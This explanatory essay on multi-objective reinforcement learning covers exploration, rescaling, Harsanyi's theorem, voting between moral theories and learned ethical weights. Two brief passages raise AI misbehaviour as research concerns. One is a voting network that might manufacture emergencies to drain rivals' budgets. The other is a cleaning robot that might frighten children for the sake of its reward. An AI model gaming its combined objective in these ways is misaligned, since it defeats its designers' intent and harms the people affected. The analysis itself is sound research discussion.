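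κ is a weight, so its meaning depends on the units of the rewards. Suppose a familiar action has Q = 0.5 and U = −1, and a less familiar one has Q = 0.4 and U = −0.5. With κ = 0.5, the agent tries the less familiar action, which scores 0.15 against 0. If the designer multiplies all the ordinary rewards by 100 and leaves κ alone, the familiar action wins by 49.5 to 39.75. Morere and Ramos did multiply the rewards by 100 in one experiment, and their method performed as well as before, but they had also rescaled κ to keep the balance the same. Added bonuses did worse even with this correction.

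How fast κ falls also matters. In the taxi task, reducing it almost immediately gave good results quickly, while a slower reduction did worse at first but later found a better policy.

Morere and Ramos studied tasks with one ordinary objective. With several objectives, Q is a vector, so the agent needs weights for them as well as κ, unless it ignores the ordinary rewards while exploring. Even then, if curiosity depends on the total variance of the Q-values, a change of units that multiplies one objective by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, and the agent becomes curious mainly about that objective.

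Counting visits avoids this, as in Chaput's rule of choosing the least-tried action. However, the counts depend on which situations the agent treats as the same state. Chaput also suggests using curiosity to find actions that the hand-set exploration profiles miss. The agent would start with those profiles and then try other areas, leaving an area early if every action it found there was dominated.

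### Keeping different ways of acting

Quality-diversity search keeps solutions that work in different ways, even if some have worse scores. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, and the algorithm keeps the best solution it finds in each one. With several objectives, it can keep a separate Pareto front in each cell.

Suppose settings A, C and E heat the house mainly at night, while B and D heat it mainly by day. The system then finds a daytime setting, G, worth (6, 6). An ordinary search would discard G because C dominates it, but a quality-diversity search would keep it because neither of the other daytime settings, B and D, dominates it. Keeping G is useful if the boiler is next to a bedroom and nobody included noise as an objective.

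The designer defines the cells according to which differences they think matter. Dividing each of the six numbers in a smart-grid action into three levels would make 729 cells, so a bootstrap phase of 10,000 steps would average about 14 trials per cell. Using only one of the numbers would make three cells, but the search could then miss differences in the other five. The algorithm also fills cells that contain only bad solutions, so someone has to remove those solutions before a user sees them.

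### The disagreement about extreme solutions

Van Moffaert and colleagues call the extreme solutions the least interesting for the user, because each maximises one objective regardless of the others. Exploration profiles that give one value a weight of 0.9 are designed to find solutions near those extremes. In the heating example, such a profile would select E if it favoured comfort and A if it favoured savings, while a generalist profile would select C.

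Van Moffaert and colleagues made their remark while defending the Chebyshev score in their 2013 experiment. On generalised spread, a measure where lower is better, the weighted sum got almost exactly 0 in Deep Sea Treasure and the Chebyshev score got 0.743. The weighted sum had found only the two ends of the front, and the researchers object that the measure considers only those ends. This is a good reason to distrust the measure, but it doesn't show that the ends are useless. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that users benefit from a choice between very different policies.

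The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. Van Moffaert and colleagues describe what a user is likely to choose, while the specialised profiles determine the range of alternatives the user sees. A resident who is likely to choose C can still learn from A and E how much comfort and savings C gives up. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp also need the extremes, even though they consider them unpromising, because their algorithm uses them to set the scale.

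Some users want an extreme. For example, a resident who is ill may care only about warmth. In Deep Sea Treasure, the two extremes are the only policies worth keeping for a user who cares about averages. Leaving extremes out of the search therefore seems unwise. Whether to show them is harder to decide when space is limited. Chaput's interface showed about four actions per dilemma, so showing one extreme for each of four moral values would leave no room for a compromise. Showing the best attainable score for each value beside the compromises would take less space.

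### What rescaling changes

Some of these measures are unaffected by a change of units, but a curved rescaling can still change their results. For example, a designer might think that large savings matter disproportionately and replace each savings score s with s²/10. The five scores become 10, 8.1, 4.9, 0.9 and 0. Their order is the same, so no setting starts to dominate another, but several measures now favour B:

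| Measure | Original scores | Savings × 10 | Savings s²/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | C | A | B |
| Distance beyond the line | C | C | B |
| Hypervolume contribution, near poor point | C | C | B |
| Distance from nearest result | A | D and E | A |

Guerreiro and colleagues note that multiplying an objective by a constant doesn't change how hypervolume ranks sets of solutions. This is true if the designer rescales the poor point too, as in the table. Pareto dominance is unaffected even by curved rescaling, but by that measure all five settings are equally interesting.

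Vermetten and Rook (2026), in *Exploration of Pareto-preserving Search Space Transformations in Multi-objective Test Functions*, point out that many single-objective algorithms behave the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, while multi-objective ones don't. They also show that how a program's actions are described can matter as much as how they are scored. They rotated the inputs of a standard test problem without changing which results were attainable. The algorithm MOEA/D, which had done extremely well on the original problem, did worse than random search on all four rotated versions. They attribute this to the algorithms' tendency to change one input at a time when creating new solutions. On the original problem, the best solutions lay along the axes, so these changes often led from one good solution to another.

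## Weights on moral objectives

A resident who weights comfort and savings badly gets a cold house or a high bill. When the objectives stand for moral values, or for the interests of different people, the weights also determine whose gains can make up for whose losses. Setting them requires ethical assumptions that don't follow from the mathematics of scalarisation.

### What a single score leaves out

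Suppose an agent's choice affects two people, and each objective measures one person's well-being from 0 to 1. The average gives (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) the same score, although the second outcome leaves one person with nothing. The minimum scores these outcomes differently, but it gives (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) the same score. An agent that maximises the minimum therefore has no reason to prefer (0.2, 0.8), even though it is better for the second person and no worse for the first.

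Every continuous score of two or more objectives has ties like these, because it maps a plane of vectors onto a line. A tie does no harm if the tied outcomes are equally good, but whether they are is a moral judgement. Someone who uses the average assumes that only the total matters, while someone who uses the minimum assumes that only the worst-off person matters.

When two outcomes have the same lowest value, a designer can break the tie by comparing their second-lowest values. This rule, called leximin, ranks (0.2, 0.8) above (0.2, 0.2). It also ranks (0.21, 0.21) above (0.2, 1), so a gain of 0.01 for one person outweighs a loss of 0.79 for the other.

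### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for using a weighted sum in ethics is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns how to combine several people's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities, but it can also be applied to moral values in place of people. The theorem has three premises.

The first premise is that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate some of them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

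- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

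Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of some utility function u. These preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit.

The second premise is that the overall ranking, the one the agent should follow, satisfies the same four axioms. This ranking therefore has its own utility function U.

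The third premise is the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries rank equally overall. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first ranks higher overall.

It follows that

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant,

with positive weights. The proof is short. By the Pareto principle, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities have the same U, so U depends only on the list of expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility, and by the second premise it averages U as well. A function that turns averages into averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

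A designer who prefers another score to the weighted sum, such as the minimum of people's utilities, faces a difficulty. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) or choose (0.49, 0.49) for certain, where the numbers are two people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Both people prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. If the designer applies the minimum to each outcome separately (the ESR criterion), the coin toss scores 0, and the agent chooses the certain option against both people's preferences. If the designer applies the minimum to the expected utilities (SER), the coin toss scores 0.5, but this violates independence, because a mixture of two options that each score 0 beats both.

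### Objections to the theorem

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't give their values. Multiplying u₁ by ten and dividing w₁ by ten leaves U unchanged, and people's individual preferences don't determine how the units of their utilities compare. To set the weights, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. This gives everyone equal weight, but the observer still has to compare being one person with being another.

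Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utility functions in Harsanyi's theorem represent choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being. Defenders answer that such choices are good evidence of how much better one outcome is for a person than another. This defence is harder to use in reinforcement learning, where designers usually write the rewards themselves. If one reward is measured in degrees of warmth and another in euros, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify a weighted sum of the two, because neither is a utility function derived from preferences.

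Another complaint is that a weighted sum ignores how evenly utility is distributed. A partial reply is that the sum still depends on how evenly resources are distributed. If two people each have utility equal to the square root of their money, splitting 100 units equally between them gives a total utility of 14.1, while giving everything to one person gives 10.

The economist Peter Diamond extended the complaint with the example of a good that only one of two people can have. If giving it to either person is equally good, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. Defenders of the theorem can reply that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from never having had a chance. Describing the outcomes this way makes a preference for the coin toss consistent with the axiom, but the axiom rules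 out much less if designers may redescribe outcomes whenever a ranking looks wrong.

A designer could also add equity as an extra objective, as Chaput did in the smart grid. But this can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose the score is the sum of two people's utilities minus twice the difference between them. Then (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.0 and (0.6, 0.9) scores 0.9, so the agent chooses the outcome that is worse for both.

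The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a project would give Ann 1 and Ben −2 if it succeeds, and the reverse if it fails. Ann thinks it has a 90% chance of success and Ben thinks 10%, so each expects to gain 0.7. The Pareto principle favours the project, but the total is −1 whatever happens. One reply is to apply the principle only when people agree on the probabilities. An agent meets this condition automatically if it uses a single model of its environment to predict every objective, but not if it learns from people's votes on policies, because their votes mix what they value with what they expect.

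Completeness is doubtful for moral values too. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all, and mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared. An agent that can't compare two values still has to act, but its choice doesn't show that one outweighs the other.

### Multiplying a moral theory by ten

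*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) studies agents that are unsure which ethical theory is right and have no common scale for comparing the theories' rewards. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that it is correct. The obvious method is to weight each theory's rewards by its credence and add them up.

They tested this on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can stand on a switch to divert it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism, in this version, counts everyone harmed. Deontology judges actions by rules, and here it counts only harm that the agent causes. Two further versions add a large man whom the agent can push in front of the trolley, or a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people:

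| Version | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley, hitting 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing, hitting X | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Divert the trolley, hitting 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing, hitting X | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley, hitting 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing, hitting X | −X | 0 |
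| Doomsday | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

With X = 5 and equal credences, diverting the trolley in the classic version scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so the agent diverts it. If the designer multiplies the deontological rewards by ten, diverting scores −5.5, so the agent does nothing. Both versions of deontology rank every option and every gamble identically, so there is no reason within the theory to choose one over the other.

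A change of units causes the same problem in Deep Sea Treasure, but there a user could say how many steps a unit of treasure was worth. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that there may be no fact about how many people harmed equal one broken rule. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) makes the same criticism and adds that, without a common scale, the choice of policy from the Pareto front is underdetermined.

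### Voting between theories

Ecoffet and Lehman instead give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards. In their first method, Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory. All the networks start an episode with the same budget and spend it on votes for or against actions. The program multiplies each network's votes by its theory's credence and carries out the action with the highest total. The networks train against one another, each to maximise its own theory's rewards.

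The result doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it can also fail to reflect how much is at stake. In a single classic trolley problem, both networks spend their whole budget on the action their theory ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the networks weren't given the second X in advance, they saved some of their budget if the first X was low.

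Nash voting is also bad at compromise. In the double version, diverting the trolley avoids the worst result under either theory, but it is not the best option under either once X is greater than 1. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing. Training was often unstable, and Ecoffet and Lehman worry that a network might learn to create emergencies that use up the other networks' budgets.

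Their second method, variance voting, makes the votes follow the theories' actual values. It chooses the action with the highest

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, μᵢ(s) is the average of its Q-values across the actions in state s, and σᵢ² is the variance of those Q-values, averaged over the states the agent visits. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten multiplies its σ by ten too, so nothing changes.

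For example, if we treat each trolley problem as a single decision and spread X evenly between 1 and 10, σ in the classic version is 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if X is above about 6.2. In the double version, it chooses the compromise if X is above about 3.3. The stakes matter because σ is an average over many values of X. If X were always the same, both theories' votes in the classic version would be equally strong before the credences are applied.

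The weakness of variance voting is that options no theory favours can change the result. Adding the doomsday action raises σ to about 140 for utilitarianism but only to 4.5 for deontology. With equal credences, the agent now diverts the trolley only if X is above about 32, which never happens within the tested range. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of shift in their experiments. Deleting doomsday from the list would solve the problem here because both theories rank it last, but a third theory with a tiny credence might favour it, and it would then have to be restored.

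Picking one theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence, also avoids the problem of scale. But it rules out compromise, and it can be dangerous if the agent picks again at every step. A theory that favours doomsday and has a credence of 0.1% has a 63% chance of being picked at least once in 1,000 steps.

In a system that combines moral theories, the way variants of a theory are counted can change which theory wins. Suppose each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size. Utilitarianism at 60% casts a vote of 0.77 and beats deontology at 40%, which casts 0.63. Splitting deontology into two variants at 20% each raises its total to 0.89, so it wins although nobody's beliefs about right and wrong have changed. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

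The later actions assumed in calculating each theory's Q-values also matter. In one test, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. With ordinary Q-learning, the utilitarian Q-values are calculated as if the push will follow, so the agent often lies, then fails to push and lets the trolley hit X people. Updating every theory's Q-values with the action the combined policy actually takes removes this problem, apart from rare errors in training.

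These experiments illustrate the methods' logic well, but they give little evidence of how often the problems would occur elsewhere. Each used a single training run, and where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the result that seemed closest to equilibrium. Variance voting is still a weighted sum, with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ, so it respects the Pareto principle. But it solves the problem of scale only by letting the weights depend on which options and situations the agent encounters.

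### A weight large enough to guarantee ethical behaviour

If morality should always come before the agent's task, nobody needs to know exactly how much it matters. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, compute a weight just large enough that every optimal policy is ethical. The agent has an individual objective and an ethical one, which penalises breaking a norm and rewards praiseworthy actions. The method has three steps:

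1. Compute the value vectors on the convex hull.
2. Find the vector with the highest ethical value and the one with the second highest.
3. Fix the individual weight at 1 and find the ethical weight at which these two vectors tie. Any higher weight makes the most ethical policy the only optimum.

Their example is a game in which an agent walking to its destination finds rubbish blocking the way. It can push the rubbish aside, which may hit another walker, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Three policies are on the hull:

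| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Ethical weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the other walker | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting the other walker | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The last two policies tie at a weight of (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1, and an ordinary Q-learning agent settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

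In any finite problem, the ethical objective can be given a large enough weight that the optimal policy is ethical, provided that some policy breaks no norms and also earns as much praise as possible. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the highest ethical value exceeds the next highest by a fixed amount. The other policies' advantage on the individual objective is also limited, so a large enough weight makes the ethical difference outweigh it.

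The weight of 7 depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplied the individual rewards by ten, the method would return 70 and the agent would behave the same way, so the 7 doesn't mean that civility is seven times as important as arriving quickly. The method handles the problem of scale elegantly, but only for someone who accepts that moral objectives take absolute priority over individual ones. The agent gives up more than half its remaining individual value to go from harmless to praiseworthy behaviour, and would do the same for a much smaller moral gain.

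The method also depends on the designer to get the ethical rewards right, and a high weight magnifies any mistake in them. It must solve the multi-objective problem before the agent starts learning. Its guarantee covers the final optimal policy, not what the agent does while it learns. The paper covers a single moral value and deliberately excludes moral dilemmas.

A 2023 extension covers several values, according to the 2024 review by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon. The extension builds the rewards from a "value system" and again computes suitable weights. Someone still has to decide how the values relate to one another. In the 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggested ranking them in advance.

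*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) compares this kind of training with an agent that uses rules instead of moral weights. The agent delivers parcels across a narrow bridge, where it may push people off or see someone drowning in the river below. When a moral judge corrects a mistake, the agent learns a rule, such as that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, or which of two reasons takes priority. Dargasz considers the comparison promising for the rule-based agent but reports limitations in the design and the prototype. One difficulty is that a fixed priority ignores probability, so an agent that always puts rescue first could push someone off the bridge for a very small chance of saving someone else.

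### Learning the weights from comparisons

People who can't state their weights may still be able to say which of two results they prefer. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, use such comparisons to combine the norms of several experts. Their system first learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It then shows one person pairs of episodes and learns how to weight the reward functions from that person's choices. If two episodes have total reward vectors r₁ and r₂, it assumes that the person prefers the first with probability

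exp(w · r₁) / (exp(w · r₁) + exp(w · r₂)).

Suppose only two weight vectors were possible, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and both were equally likely. The person then prefers an episode worth (3, 1) to one worth (1, 3). This choice had probability 0.77 under the first weight vector and 0.23 under the second, so the first is now 77% likely. The system trains the agent on the average weights, 0.66 and 0.34, and then asks the person to compare another pair of episodes. It tries to choose pairs for which either answer would rule out many weight vectors.

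Peschl and colleagues deal with the problem of scale by asking a person how to trade off the objectives. The scale of the rewards still affects how much each answer changes the estimated weights, so they divide each learned reward by the return of a policy trained to imitate the expert whose behaviour the reward was learned from.

In one test, an agent had 75 steps to operate a fire extinguisher and rescue six people. A simulated judge always preferred the episode with more people saved and used firefighting only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. An earlier method, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone, had 1,000 comparisons and saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The extra comparisons were meant to make up for the demonstrations and firefighting reward that only MORAL received,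 so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from keeping the objectives separate.

In the second test, agents had to deliver parcels, help people, clean tiles and avoid vases. The simulated judges favoured a particular ratio of parcels delivered to people helped to tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1, and most of the trained agents came close to it. But such a judge prefers (3, 1, 1) to (6, 3, 3), although the second is better on all three counts. The test therefore shows that the judges' comparisons can steer agents towards a chosen ratio, but not that they lead to better results.

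Peschl and colleagues also tried a hostile judge who always preferred the episode with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer and fewer vases, because both experts had avoided them and the weights can't be negative. This restriction protects against a bad judge if the experts are good, but it also stops a good judge from correcting a prejudice that all the experts share.

Programs gave all the answers in these tests, and real people are less consistent. When one answer in ten was random, the results became noticeably less accurate. A single judge also settles the final trade-off, and the method leaves open who should be the judge when the experts disagree about ethics.

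### Leaving the choice to the user

Chaput's system lets the user settle each new kind of dilemma, so nobody needs a common scale for equity and comfort. This assumes that the user is entitled to decide, but a resident who puts low bills before equity also chooses for the neighbours who share the grid.

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon acknowledge that a user's preferences can conflict with the norms an agent should follow. They also warn that people's observed preferences can differ from their true ones, a problem that affects comparisons as much as direct choices.

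A system can limit the user's power by removing forbidden actions first and letting the user choose among the rest. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a design with such a filter, although a program, rather than the user, then chooses between a policy based on good character and one based on outcomes. They present it as a conceptual framework and report no experiments. The filter raises the question of absolute priority again, since someone must decide which moral considerations are strong enough to forbid an action.

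### Is a single reward enough?

The disagreement about moral weights is part of a wider one about whether agents need more than one reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities associated with intelligence could arise from maximising a single reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again and social skills to stop other animals from stealing them. Silver, Singh and colleagues write that if a task has several objectives, a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

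The best evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although it had no separate objective for either. This shows that one reward can produce many skills in a game with a clear winner. The claim that the same holds for general intelligence is a conjecture, which the paper supports with plausible examples rather than experiments.

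*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise and that no single number can represent some preferences, such as lexicographic ones. Both points are correct, with conditions. The first doesn't apply to users who care about averages and accept random policies. The second is limited because a large weight can reproduce a strict priority when there are finitely many policies to compare, as in the rubbish game.

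Strict priority also has a drawback, because it violates continuity. If safety always comes first, no amount of time saved can justify even a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of an accident. Few people make decisions this way, so it isn't obvious that an agent should.

Bowling and colleagues have since worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express, and checked the proof by computer. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time. Without discounting, the fifth axiom means that if two histories are equally likely, it makes no difference which one has an extra step added at the start.

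The fifth axiom rules out scoring an episode by the minimum across its objectives. Suppose two equally likely histories are worth (0, 1) and (1, 0), and an extra step is worth (1, 0). Adding the step to the first history gives (1, 1), so the average score of the two histories is 0.5. Adding it to the second instead gives (2, 0), and the average is 0. Scoring by the minimum satisfies the other four axioms, so a single reward can express this goal if the reward may depend on past rewards.

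Given Harsanyi's theorem and this result, critics of a single reward have a philosophical task as well as a technical one. They have to explain why a sensible moral goal would break one of the axioms. Diamond's coin toss is a serious attempt at an explanation, but the existence of several objectives does not by itself explain it.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument about learning is more persuasive. An agent that stores reward vectors can rescore its past experience when the weights change, while an agent that received only a combined score has to gather new experience. This advantage matters for moral objectives because people's views change, and it holds even if the right score is always a weighted sum.

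Their biological argument is weaker. They point out that animals have separate systems for needs such as pain, which demands an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait, and conclude that no single signal could combine the two. But a single reward can depend on both how hungry the animal is and how badly it is hurt. The fact that evolution produced separate systems doesn't show that they were the only solution.

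Vamplew and colleagues also argue that building general intelligence on a single reward would create unacceptable risks. Silver and colleagues' own example illustrates the concern. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness learns, among other things, to encourage young children to make less mess, and it would earn the same reward for frightening them as for encouraging them kindly. Silver and colleagues could accept this, because they claim that many rewards would produce intelligence, not that all of them would produce good behaviour. Adding the children's well-being as a second objective would help, but so would including it in the single reward, and both require someone to think of it first.

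Even an agent with separate objectives has to choose one action. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any ethical agent built with reinforcement learning can avoid turning its moral guidance back into a single number. They suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself rather than in any particular algorithm.
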